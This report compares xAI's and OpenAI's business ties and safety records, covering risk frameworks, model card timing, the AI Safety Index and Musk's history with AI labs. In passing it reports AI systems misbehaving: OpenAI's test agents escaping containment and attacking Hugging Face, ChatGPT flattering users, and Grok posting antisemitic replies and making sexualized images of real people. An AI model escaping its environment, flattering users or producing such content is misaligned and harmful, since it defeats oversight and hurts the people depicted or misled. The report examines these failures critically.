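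On 28 August, two weeks after the purchase, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying Cursor. It proposed to end access on 12 November, the longest notice its contract allowed, and to provide no new models in the meantime. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI wrote that it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms, given its "experience with Elon Musk's companies violating contracts". It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought the company, without saying how, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms.

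Musk admitted to distillation, and OpenAI called it a violation of its terms. That conclusion is reasonable given what the terms forbid, but no court has ruled on it.

The worry about distillation makes sense for a product like Cursor, because programmers' questions to OpenAI's model and the model's answers both pass through it. Cursor's owner could in principle save millions of answers to the kind of problem it wants Grok to solve, while customers supply the questions and pay for the answers. The market research firm IDC (2026) concluded from the dispute that distillation had become a "first-order competitive risk" for companies that supply AI.

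OpenAI had other reasons to act. Its contract gave it only a limited time to cancel after Cursor changed hands, so it would have lost that right if it had waited to see how SpaceX behaved. It was also about to release a much stronger model, Astra, and said it was now more accountable for how people used its models. Its own coding product, Codex, stood to gain if Cursor got worse, though OpenAI did not mention this. It did not accuse Cursor itself of breaking any rules. Customers could still have used OpenAI's models in Cursor through their own OpenAI accounts. The answers would then have appeared in a program that SpaceX owned, so the cutoff would have reduced the risk of copying but not removed it.

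When OpenAI planned to cut off its models for Cursor, which SpaceX owns, Musk wrote on X, "I couldn't care less." But Shah and Kalia reported in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* that Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder who had become a SpaceX executive, was talking to OpenAI to resolve the matter. Truell's efforts are better evidence of what SpaceX wanted than Musk's post. Within hours, Anthropic said it would provide more computing power for its Claude models in Cursor, so OpenAI's withdrawal would probably have sent some of OpenAI's customers to Anthropic.

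OpenAI extended Cursor's access instead of cutting it off on 12 November, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement to keep its models in the product, which SpaceX had renamed Grok Build that week. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the deal covers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, which OpenAI had planned to withhold. Grok Build confirmed the agreement and said it was "committed to supporting a variety of third-party models". *OpenAI与SpaceX达成新协议，GPT-6.2将接入Grok Build* (凤凰网, 2026) lists Anthropic among the other model suppliers.

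OpenAI credited "important technical progress" by both companies and said that the agreement strengthened the protections on how SpaceX could use its models and their outputs. If OpenAI can now detect or prevent large-scale copying, it has less need to trust Musk, and the reversal fits the reasons it gave in August. But neither company has explained the protections, and *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Dunya News, reports that neither disclosed the financial terms. The two companies may have decided that they were losing too much business. Although Musk had said he didn't care about OpenAI's models, SpaceX worked for three months to keep them.

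### Renting computers to competitors

xAI's most valuable possession may be its data centers. It built the first, Colossus, in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days in 2024, and later added a larger one, Colossus 2. Every large lab is short of computing power, and in 2026 SpaceX began renting some of xAI's to other labs.

Anthropic came first, agreeing in May to take all the capacity of the original Colossus. In June, Google agreed to pay $920 million a month. Later that month, SpaceX signed a smaller contract with Reflection AI, a startup that plans to build open models and was founded by two former DeepMind researchers. Reflection will pay $150 million a month from July 2026, according to *Elon Musk’s SpaceX Turns to Reflection AI in $6.3B Compute Deal* (Curry, 2026).

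These are large sums even for SpaceX. At $920 million a month, Google alone would pay about $11 billion a year, more than three times xAI's entire revenue in 2025. That revenue was $3.2 billion, when xAI already owned X, and its operating loss was $6.4 billion. The rent makes competitors some of xAI's most important customers, though SpaceX still has to pay for the chips, power and buildings.

xAI probably didn't need all its computers to train and run its own models, since it rented so many out. Grok may have had too few users to keep them busy. Musk said xAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2 by the time it rented out the first site. Both explanations may be true. The rent also came at a good time for SpaceX, just before its stock market listing.

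Anthropic also gains computing power for Claude from the arrangement, and through Cursor it reaches programmers who might otherwise use only Grok. IDC describes the relationship as an alliance based on computing power, distribution and each company's competitive interests. The two companies don't have to agree about safety to work together, and either could decide it no longer needs the other.

Renting computers to Google and Anthropic helps them build stronger models, which is odd for a company that Musk started partly as an alternative to Google. Renting to Anthropic and Reflection could still serve his original purpose of stopping any one company from controlling AI, because it gives them more computing power to compete. It is harder to see how helping Google serves that purpose.

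### What xAI could not have without its rivals

The renamed Cursor most clearly needs other labs. Its customers pay partly for the freedom to choose between models, so a version with only Grok would probably be less popular. Losing only OpenAI's models would hurt it less, because it would still have Claude. The rental business also needs other labs, since few other customers could use a whole data center full of AI chips. It doesn't need OpenAI as a tenant, although Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI.

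Grok's image as the rebellious chatbot depends on having competitors that are more cautious, but they could come from any lab. OpenAI mattered most in 2023 because ChatGPT was the best-known chatbot.

The hardest part to judge is how much Grok owes to OpenAI. xAI had its own engineers, computers and access to X's posts, so it could probably have built a chatbot without distilling anything. Whether that chatbot would have been nearly as good depends on how much xAI distilled, which Musk didn't say. xAI has also shown that it can replace what it borrows. When Grok began generating images in August 2024, it used Flux, a model from the German company Black Forest Labs, but within four months xAI had substituted its own. Many of the engineers who made this possible, however, had learned the work at other labs. Babuschkin had come from DeepMind and Kyle Kosic from OpenAI, and a company that started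 in March 2023 could not have released a chatbot that November without people who were already trained.

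## How does xAI's safety record compare with OpenAI's?

xAI's safety record is weaker than OpenAI's on most of the measures that outsiders can check. OpenAI runs and publishes more safety tests, usually reports them on the day a model comes out, and lets more outsiders test its models. xAI has released models weeks before their safety reports, and Grok has caused two of the worst public scandals of any chatbot. But OpenAI has weakened several of its own promises, families are suing it over deaths, and its experimental agents have hacked another company.

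### Risk frameworks

A risk framework is a company's published policy for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. A complete framework specifies a danger, such as the model helping someone make a biological weapon, the tests the company will run for it, and what result would be alarming. It also specifies what the company must do after an alarming result and who decides. Without those last two parts, a company could follow its framework and still release a model that failed every test.

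OpenAI published the first version of its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI promised to write its own (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). The draft it released on 10 February 2025 applied only to "future models not currently in development" (xAI, 2025), so it didn't cover Grok 3, which came out a week later. xAI said it would update the draft within three months, but the revision is dated 20 August, about three months late.

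In that revision, xAI (2025) wrote that it was setting out "quantitative thresholds" for managing the risks of malicious use and loss of control. It issued another version on 31 December. The next version (xAI, 2026) took effect on 30 June 2026 and covers four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and people losing control of an AI. It commits xAI to releasing a model only if xAI finds the risks "acceptable". But it sets no numerical threshold for unacceptable risk and doesn't name anyone who decides, and its section on governance is two sentences long.

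The same document commits xAI to protecting Grok against large-scale distillation. Two months earlier, Musk had admitted that xAI had itself distilled OpenAI's models.

OpenAI's policy is more complete than xAI's. It sorts dangerous abilities into two levels, High and Critical, and ties safeguards to each. In 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which applies parts of the older policy to the company's legal duties and covers risk tiers, outside experts and who is responsible for what.

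However, OpenAI's leaders can overrule the internal group that advises them on safety. Since April 2025, OpenAI's safety policy has also allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards.

### Safety reports and their timing

A system card, which xAI calls a model card, is a developer's published account of a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without one. Nolan reported this in Fortune eight days later, and xAI didn't answer the magazine's questions. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist working on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible" and objected that nobody outside xAI could tell what safety training Grok 4 had received. He worked for a competitor, but he was right that the report was missing. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, six weeks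 after the release.

xAI said that safeguards, not a lack of ability, kept Grok 4 from helping with biological and chemical weapons. If so, the public most needed to know whether the safeguards worked, and for six weeks it had no report on them. Some people online defended xAI by arguing that a chatbot's refusal to give out the formula for a nerve agent adds little safety, since what matters is how capable the model is. That may be true of a formula anyone can look up, but xAI's own statement implies that Grok 4's safeguards mattered more than that.

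xAI has been more punctual since then, but not consistently. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) came out with the model on 17 November. According to AI CERTs, developers got Grok 4.20 on 10 March 2026, four weeks before the date on xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments before or when they release a new frontier model. A four-week delay would be hard to square with that rule, unless xAI published the summary somewhere else.

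Grok 4.5 followed on 8 July (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (Park, 2026) said the model launched without a card. xAI did publish one, but it is unclear whether that was at launch or later.

SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) appeared on 12 August, the day SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) covered the launch. The card is much fuller than xAI's early efforts and reports tests of jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards), child safety, self-harm, honesty and flattery. But its stated "primary purpose" is to detail what the model can do. About 20 pages cover coding, office work, engineering and similar skills, and about half as many cover cyberattacks, biology and safety. Five days after the launch, xAI corrected several results, including those for self-harm and honesty.

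The card also reports how well Grok 4.6 helps with AI research. OpenAI tests for this ability because it considers it a danger: an AI that speeds up AI research could make progress too fast for anyone to control. xAI leaves it off the card's list of safety topics and presents it as a selling point.

OpenAI's record is better than xAI's but not perfect. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is dated 9 July 2026, the day the model was released to the public. According to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, OpenAI had already given the model to selected partners in June, restricting access at the request of the US government, which wanted to assess the model's abilities. In 2025, however, OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was not a frontier model. The argument was reasonable, since OpenAI had stronger models by then, but it let the company decide for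 itself which models required a public report.

### Who tests the models, and who works on safety

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists the tests that each company reported for one recent model, Grok 4.1 for xAI and GPT-5.5 for OpenAI. On biological and chemical weapons, xAI tested Grok 4.1's general knowledge, its ability to correct faulty laboratory protocols, and its understanding of scientific papers, genetic cloning and chemistry. xAI compared the model's results with those of people and other models, but did not assign it a risk level.

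OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5 included 350 unpublished virology questions, laboratory problems that scientists with PhDs had also answered, and tasks in which the model had to design DNA and pick out working proteins. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and a US government institute ran their own tests. OpenAI concluded that the model had reached its High level but not its Critical level, and applied safeguards to match.

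The difference is similar for cyberattacks. xAI reported results from two standard benchmarks. OpenAI had GPT-5.5 attack 15 simulated networks and look for flaws in widely used software, and British and American government institutes tested it too. More testing doesn't in itself make a model safer, but a company can't know which safeguards it needs without testing for the danger. GPT-5.5 may also have needed more testing because it could do more.

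OpenAI's outside testing has weaknesses. OpenAI pays some of the testers, which makes them less independent. It has also disclosed that outsiders finished testing a model only after its staff had been using it widely for some time. The delay matters because a model can do damage before it is sold, as OpenAI found out in July 2026. xAI also uses some outside testers, and gave them an early version of Grok 4.20 to see which requests it would refuse.

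There is little evidence about how many people at xAI work on safety. The institute's reviewers found no sign of "a meaningful safety team", but xAI had not answered their survey and doesn't publish staff numbers, so they could have missed a small team.

OpenAI's safety researchers publish a good deal, but the company broke a promise to them. In July 2023 it pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team that would work out how to control AI smarter than people. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after the team's two leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned.

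### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies about twice a year. Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015, so it is unlikely to be biased against him. It published its latest edition in July 2026, and the method goes like this:

1. Staff collect evidence on 37 indicators in six areas from public documents, news reports and a survey of the companies. This time they stopped on 3 June 2026.
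2. Seven outside experts, among them the AI researcher Stuart Russell, grade each company from A+ to F in the areas they know about. They grade against fixed standards and not on a curve, and they decide for themselves how much each indicator matters.
3. The institute turns the grades into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averages the experts' grades in each area, then averages the six areas.

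xAI scored 0.65, an F, and came seventh of nine companies. OpenAI came second with 2.28, which the institute lists as a C in its table and a C+ in its text. The previous grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Area | xAI, winter 2025 | xAI, summer 2026 | OpenAI, winter 2025 | OpenAI, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D | D- | B | C+ |
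| Current harms | F | F | C- | C |
| Safety frameworks | D+ | D | C+ | C+ |
| Existential safety | F | F | D | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | D | F | C+ | C |
| Information sharing | C | D | B | B- |
| Overall | D | F | C+ | C |

The existential safety area covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. OpenAI's D+ tied for the best grade in this area, and reviewers thought that even the leading companies had no explicit strategy.

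The index has limits. Companies choose what to publish, so a careful but secretive company would score badly, and the institute can't check whether what they publish is true. xAI skipped the survey for the first time, which left reviewers with less evidence and also counted against it directly, because answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators. Another indicator rewards companies for endorsing a statement, organized by the institute, against building superintelligence.

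The risk assessment was also out of date for xAI. The institute examined Grok 4.1, although xAI had published its card for Grok 4.20 eight weeks before the institute stopped collecting evidence. The June 2026 framework and the fuller Grok 4.6 card came out too late to be included.

These problems are too small to explain the gap. If newer evidence had raised xAI's grade for risk assessment from D- to C+, the same as OpenAI's, its score in that area would have risen by about 1.6 points. Risk assessment is one of six areas, so xAI's overall score would have risen by about 0.27, to 0.92, which is still well under half of OpenAI's.

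xAI did better than OpenAI on one indicator because it has published some of its system prompts, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. OpenAI hasn't published any, but unlike xAI, it publishes a long description of how its models should behave.

### Two scandals at xAI

On 4 July 2025, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Four days later, the version of Grok that replies to people on X praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

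xAI blamed a change to the instructions that its software gave Grok before each reply, and said the underlying model was not at fault. The new instructions told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. When extremists wrote to it, it therefore answered like an extremist. xAI said the change was active for 16 hours. Nobody has published a reliable count of the posts, but they appeared in public on one of the world's largest social networks.

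xAI deleted posts, stopped Grok from replying in text for a while, removed the instructions, apologized for the "horrific behavior" and published the new instructions. That was a fairly quick and open response. But in May, after Grok had started bringing up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations, xAI had promised that employees would no longer be able to change its instructions without review. Two months later, either nobody reviewed the change or the reviewers didn't try it on the sort of people who post on X.

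The second scandal was worse because it had direct victims. In late December 2025, X made it easy for users to have Grok edit any photo posted there. Many asked it to undress women, and in some cases children, and Grok often did so in public replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X once sued, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. These totals are uncertain, but even a tenth as many would be a serious failure.

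xAI was slow to fix this. In January 2026, X limited image generation through Grok's replies to paying subscribers, but people could still make images for free on Grok's own app and website. Some days later it said it would stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, regulators elsewhere opened investigations, and victims sued.

Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), updated by the children's advocacy group on 22 January, rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable" after tests on the app, the website and X. It cited weak age checks and failing content moderation. The group has worked with OpenAI since 2024, so it isn't a neutral judge between the two companies, but the images were public. When SpaceX filed to sell shares that May, it disclosed a wide range of legal and regulatory risks around Grok, according to *SpaceX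 US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks* (Swift, 2026).

The two failures had different causes. In July 2025, xAI gave Grok bad instructions while trying to make it less politically correct. In the image scandal, Grok did what its users asked. xAI had not built safeguards to stop it, although people had been using AI to make fake nude pictures for years.

### OpenAI's failures

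OpenAI also released a bad update in April 2025, which made ChatGPT flatter users and agree with them too readily. It withdrew the update within days and later admitted that some of its testers had felt something was off before the release. The result was less shocking than "MechaHitler", but flattery can be dangerous for someone who is delusional or suicidal.

The most serious claims against OpenAI concern deaths. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in 2025, allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and that OpenAI removed safeguards over time. Other families have brought similar suits. OpenAI added parental controls after the Raines sued. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT harms minors (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). No court has decided these claims,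 and it is hard to prove that a chatbot caused a suicide.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*). This incident is closer to what Musk and Altman feared in 2015 than either Grok scandal, because the agents escaped an environment that was supposed to be secure. Agents from Anthropic did something similar. xAI hasn't disclosed an incident of this kind, which could mean that it has better containment, weaker agents or less openness.

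OpenAI has retreated from written commitments too. The Future of Life Institute lists it among four companies that weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. xAI is not among the four, but it had promised less to begin with, so counting broken promises alone would favor it. OpenAI has also dropped its ban on military uses of its models, and xAI has said it will supply the military "without ideological constraints".

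### xAI's defense

xAI argues in its model cards that its safeguards work. Its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) states that they curtail "a majority of the risk" and leave the model with a low risk of malicious use and loss of control. xAI also says that Grok 4.7, which it released on 21 September 2026, set records on two benchmarks for blocking requests for help with dangerous biology and hacking (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*). If independent testers confirm those scores, Grok will no longer be a weak model on these two measures, though the benchmarks don't test whether it undresses people in photos.

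xAI also objects to caution that gets in the way of honest users. It says it never quietly switches them to a weaker model, and that it wants to keep Grok useful for science and for protecting computer systems. This is a fair concern, since a chatbot that refuses a biologist's ordinary questions does harm that no safety report counts.

Musk said in his deposition that nobody had committed suicide because of Grok. As far as anyone knows, that is true, while plaintiffs have blamed ChatGPT for deaths in lawsuits. But ChatGPT has many more users. If two chatbots are equally dangerous and one has 20 times as many users, it will be involved in about 20 times as many deaths, and the smaller one may have none that anybody has noticed. To compare the danger per user, researchers would need figures that neither company publishes.

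### Public purpose and regulation

xAI gave up its status as a public benefit corporation by May 2024, around the time of Musk's first lawsuit against OpenAI. The status might not have restrained him much, because usually only a company's directors and shareholders can enforce it. Still, he dropped a legal commitment that he was free to keep. OpenAI has since taken on the same commitment, under its nonprofit.

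At the 2026 trial, Musk told the jury that people who want to profit from AI must not control it, or it could end up "killing us all", but he later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company (Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*). He also said OpenAI couldn't be safe because it sought a profit, a standard xAI also fails. When OpenAI's lawyer asked what he knew about the company's "safety card", meaning a system card, Musk replied, "Why would it be a card?" He may have been joking, but xAI had been publishing such cards for eight months.

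On regulation, Musk has a better record than OpenAI in at least one case. In 2024 he supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models test them and guard against catastrophes, even though it would have applied to xAI and could have cost him money. OpenAI opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. OpenAI later opposed SB 53, a milder bill that became law in California. Its president, Greg Brockman, has also put his own money into Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million and campaigns against AI regulation. Apart from Musk's support for SB 1047, xAI has said little about policy.

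*AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that in September 2026 Musk backed a call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to slow the development of frontier models. Altman backed it too, so it doesn't distinguish the two companies. xAI released Grok 4.7 that month. This isn't necessarily hypocritical, because someone can want every lab to slow down together and still refuse to do it alone. But Musk gave up nothing by backing the call, and in 2023 he was already setting up xAI when he signed a letter asking for a pause. His support for SB 1047 is better evidence that he would accept limits on his own company.

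The record shows a gap between the companies but not its cause. Possible factors are that xAI is younger and has been trying to catch up, that Musk dislikes filters, and that much of the staff has changed.

| Measure | xAI | OpenAI | How xAI compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk framework | Draft in February 2025, revised in August and December 2025 and June 2026; no numerical thresholds or named decision-maker in the June 2026 version | First version in December 2023; levels tied to safeguards, but leaders can overrule advisers and competitors' conduct can loosen requirements | Weaker |
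| Safety reports | Six weeks late for Grok 4, apparently four weeks late for Grok 4.20, on time for Grok 4.1 and 4.6 | Usually on release day; none for GPT-4.1 | Weaker, but improving |
| Outside testing | Some, for Grok 4.20 | Government institutes and specialist groups, though some are paid and some finish late | Weaker |
| Safety staff | No public evidence of a substantial team | Published research, but a broken promise of computing power | Evidence lacking on numbers |
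| Legal public purpose | Benefit corporation from March 2023, dropped by May 2024 | Benefit corporation since October 2025, under a nonprofit | Weaker |
| Regulation | Musk backed SB 1047; the company is mostly silent | Opposed SB 1047 and SB 53 | Stronger on SB 1047, otherwise unclear |
| Slowing down | Musk backed the September 2026 call | Altman backed it too | Similar |
| AI Safety Index, July 2026 | F (0.65) | C (2.28) | Weaker |
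| Offensive or abusive output | Antisemitic posts; sexualized images on a huge scale | Excessive flattery in April 2025 | Weaker |
| Deaths and self-harm | No known lawsuit over a death | Several lawsuits, none decided | Evidence lacking on risk per user |
| Escaped agents | None disclosed | Attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 | Evidence lacking |

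## Would Musk have built an AI lab if OpenAI had never existed?

Musk would probably have spent money on AI even without OpenAI, because he feared Google before OpenAI existed. It is less clear whether he would have started a general AI company. He had several chances before 2023 but did so only after ChatGPT's release. If he would have built something like xAI anyway, its weak safety record is some evidence of what a world without OpenAI would look like. Otherwise, xAI is one of OpenAI's effects.

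### Musk, DeepMind and Larry Page

Musk met Demis Hassabis at a conference in 2012, and Hassabis then visited SpaceX's factory. In the canteen, Musk explained that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness if a war or an asteroid ended civilization on Earth. Hassabis told him to add AI to his list of threats. Musk was silent for almost a minute, according to Isaacson, then decided that Hassabis might be right and invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor it.

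A few weeks later, Musk described DeepMind to Larry Page, an old friend whose house he often stayed at. That conversation may have helped interest Google in DeepMind, though Musk later tried to stop Google from buying it.

Musk and Larry Page fell out over whether AI was dangerous. At his birthday party in 2013, Musk argued that AI could make people irrelevant or extinct. Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed people, even in consciousness, since that would be the next stage of evolution. He called Musk a "specist", meaning someone biased in favor of his own species. At the 2026 trial, Musk said the insult came in a 2015 meeting. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist,'" he told the jury, according to *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026). They may have had the argument more than once. Neither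 account includes Page's own recollection, and Musk traced OpenAI's origin to his own argument with Page, although the first written proposal came from Altman.

Musk's actions at the time are better evidence. When he heard at the end of 2013 that Google planned to buy DeepMind, he and the investor Luke Nosek tried to raise enough money to stop the sale. During a party in Los Angeles, they called Hassabis on Skype and talked for an hour. Musk told him that Page should not control the future of AI. The attempt failed, and Google announced the purchase in January 2014. Page agreed to a safety council that included Musk, which met once. Musk then hosted dinners about how to counter Google, and in May 2015 he urged President Obama to regulate AI. Afterward he thought Obama understood the problem but would not do much about it.

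So Musk was ready to help pay for a leading AI lab two years before OpenAI's launch. But he may have wanted only to keep DeepMind away from Google, and financing the rescue wouldn't have required him to run the company. After the rescue failed, he spent the next 16 months talking and lobbying instead of founding a lab. According to his 2024 complaint, which HackerNoon's *Musk* reproduces, he thought in 2015 that Altman understood his concerns. He told the jury that Google had all the money, computers and talent, and that "there was no counterbalance" (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)).

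Altman's proposal reached Musk in the same month as the meeting with Obama, so Musk may have been about to try something himself. His emails from that November make this less likely, because he sounds as if he is persuading himself to take a bigger part in someone else's project. He wrote that he had to "bite the bullet on admitting real involvement" and that "action should follow belief" (trial exhibits described by Field in The Verge, *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*).

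### The plan for an AGI lab at Tesla

The closest Musk came to having his own AI lab was at Tesla. He had doubts about OpenAI within a year of its launch. In December 2016 he told colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that DeepMind was "moving very fast" and that making OpenAI a nonprofit might have been a mistake, because people at OpenAI felt less urgency. In June 2017 he hired Andrej Karpathy away from OpenAI to lead Tesla's computer vision work, writing that "the OpenAI guys are gonna want to kill me" but that "it had to be done".

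That year Musk also began talking about an AGI lab inside Tesla. Shivon Zilis testified that he proposed making OpenAI a Tesla subsidiary and that Altman, Brockman and Sutskever refused, according to Techzine. Around late 2017 Musk considered giving Altman a seat on Tesla's board, which Zilis said was "on the table" for a time (Bloomberg Law's *Musk Weighed Offering Altman Tesla Board Seat, Jury Told* (2026)). The seat was probably meant to win Altman over to the merger, since it would have given him some say over the company that would have owned his lab.

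The lab might have been secret. In messages to Sutskever, Zilis had passed on the idea that the AGI work could be "buried" in the car company. *Musk Companion, Former OpenAI Board Member Shivon Zilis Testifies in OpenAI Trial* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that she defended this in court. She said that all four founders wanted to avoid starting an arms race, and that anyone who expects AGI to be bad for humanity should want it to come as late as possible. This argument for secrecy is reasonable, but it is awkward for Musk, who later sued OpenAI for not being open.

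Once Musk had decided to leave OpenAI, he turned from trying to merge with it to trying to hire its staff. On the day he resigned, in February 2018, Zilis asked whether she should stay "close and friendly to OpenAI to keep info flowing". He told her to do so, but said he would actively try to move three or four people to Tesla and expected more to follow on their own. Zilis thought he had some chance of hiring Sutskever, who had looked "visibly devastated" after Musk's announcement. Musk replied that there was "little chance of OpenAI being a serious force" if he focused on AI at Tesla.

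Zilis then brought up Hassabis. She thought a good future was very unlikely unless somebody slowed him down, and she told Musk that he underestimated his own influence over Hassabis. She didn't name a method in her texts, though hiring Hassabis away from Google would have been one. Musk doubted that he could slow Hassabis "in a meaningful way".

The plan was still under way a month later, on 25 March, when Zilis told Musk that Karpathy had three candidates for Tesla's AI team, one or two of whom might meet him that Tuesday. Karpathy was also drafting an announcement of a "full-stack AI lab", which she called "tricky messaging" (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). In November Musk wrote to Gabe Newell, co-founder of the game company Valve, that he had lost confidence in OpenAI as a counterweight to Google and had "decided to attempt that through Tesla instead".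 He thought Tesla had enough cash flow to give it "at least a dark horse chance to keep Google honest".

In court, Zilis called the lab "an idea on paper" that "never got legs". She had reason to play it down, because she lives with Musk and OpenAI's lawyers were using the plan to show that he had wanted a closed, for-profit lab himself. The candidates and the draft announcement suggest that it was slightly more than an idea. But the best evidence that Musk meant it is his private email to Newell, written years before any lawsuit.

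Brockman's testimony suggests that such a lab would have neglected safety. He said that when Musk left OpenAI, he told its staff he would pursue AI inside Tesla without regard for safety. TechCentral.ie's *Musk ‘was going to hit me,’ OpenAI executive says at trial* (2026) quotes Brockman as saying that Musk saw no purpose in it if "the sheep are dictating safety and the wolves are not". Brockman was a defendant recalling a speech from eight years earlier, so the wording is uncertain.

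If Brockman's memory is accurate, Musk was arguing that careful developers can't protect anyone if careless ones get to AGI first, so they should worry about winning. Altman made a milder version of this argument in his first email about OpenAI. But any lab can see itself as the careful one. A developer who follows this reasoning will take few precautions as long as it believes that some competitor takes fewer, and Musk believed that about Google. So a Tesla lab founded in 2018 might also have had a poor safety record, even without pressure to catch up with ChatGPT.

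### Why he waited until 2023

Musk went five years without a lab after leaving OpenAI, which is odd if he wanted one this much. His emails from December 2018 explain part of the delay.

On 17 December Altman wrote to Musk that OpenAI was making "fast progress on language" and that he hoped its software could generate short stories and carry on a good dialogue within a year. Musk answered, "Sounds good". Nine days later he wrote to the founders that, without a dramatic change in execution and resources, the probability of OpenAI being relevant to DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%." He said even several hundred million dollars would not be enough, because the work needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". He compared OpenAI to Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, which he considered hopelessly behind SpaceX. As evidence of Google's lead he linked to an article about DeepMind's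 chess program AlphaZero, as PC Gamer notes.

Altman asked to meet so they could raise the percentage. He thought OpenAI had a good plan but was carrying it out too slowly. Musk replied that one should "always overestimate competitors" and that Altman was doing the opposite.

Musk had just heard about the line of research that led to ChatGPT, and it didn't change his estimate. Few people would have done better in 2018, but his reaction means he was unlikely to start a language model company then, with or without OpenAI.

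The email also suggests a simpler reason for waiting: he thought a small lab would be useless and a large one too expensive. He had told Newell a month earlier that Tesla had billions of dollars a year, though Tesla also had to spend money on making cars and was struggling to build enough Model 3s.

A lack of money can't explain the whole delay, however. Rising Tesla shares made Musk the richest person in the world in January 2021. By then OpenAI had published a paper describing GPT-3, a large language model. In September 2020 Musk had complained publicly that licensing the model exclusively to Microsoft seemed "like the opposite of open", and the next month he told Altman that OpenAI should at least change its name. So by early 2021 he had the money, the fear of Google, the beginnings of a grievance against OpenAI and a published example of the method, but he didn't found a general AI company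 for two more years.

By March 2023 three things had changed. ChatGPT had shown how many people wanted a chatbot, Microsoft had promised OpenAI another $10 billion, and Musk owned Twitter and its data. The first two depended on OpenAI. Musk's long wait is the best evidence that he would not have started xAI around 2023 without OpenAI. When he announced the company that July, Pastis (2023) pointed out in *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.’* that Musk had never before pursued AI on his own.

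### Does Tesla's AI work count?

One could argue that Tesla was Musk's AI lab during those years. It developed self-driving software and the chips to run it, a humanoid robot called Optimus, and Dojo, a supercomputer for training neural networks on video. By 2023 Tesla's cars were sending the company 160 billion frames of video a day.

Musk told Isaacson that this work put his engineers ahead of OpenAI in the race to AGI. He argued that AGI needs two abilities, using language and acting in the physical world, and that Tesla led in the second, which was harder to copy. He said Tesla would win if it and OpenAI had to swap tasks. In March 2026 he posted that Tesla would be "one of the companies to make AGI".

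Musk has a point that driving a car through a city requires a kind of intelligence that a chatbot can lack. But nobody has tried the swap, and he admitted in the same conversation that he was starting far behind OpenAI in chatbots. Zilis made a different distinction in court, where she said that Tesla worked on "practical applications" while OpenAI did fundamental research that it thought would lead to AGI.

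Musk's choices support her view. When he wanted a general AI system in 2023, he set up a new company and recruited its chief engineer from DeepMind instead of giving the job to Tesla. Tesla needed self-driving software to sell cars, whether or not Musk feared Google. Its work shows that he would have employed many AI researchers even without OpenAI, but not that he would have built frontier models.

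### If nobody had founded OpenAI

If Altman had never sent his May 2015 email and nobody else had proposed a similar lab that year, Musk would still have been afraid of Google and recently disappointed by Obama. He would most likely have funded other people's AI safety work, as he did that year with the Future of Life Institute, and he might well have backed another team of researchers as a counterweight to Google. We can be fairly confident of this because he had already tried to do much the same with DeepMind.

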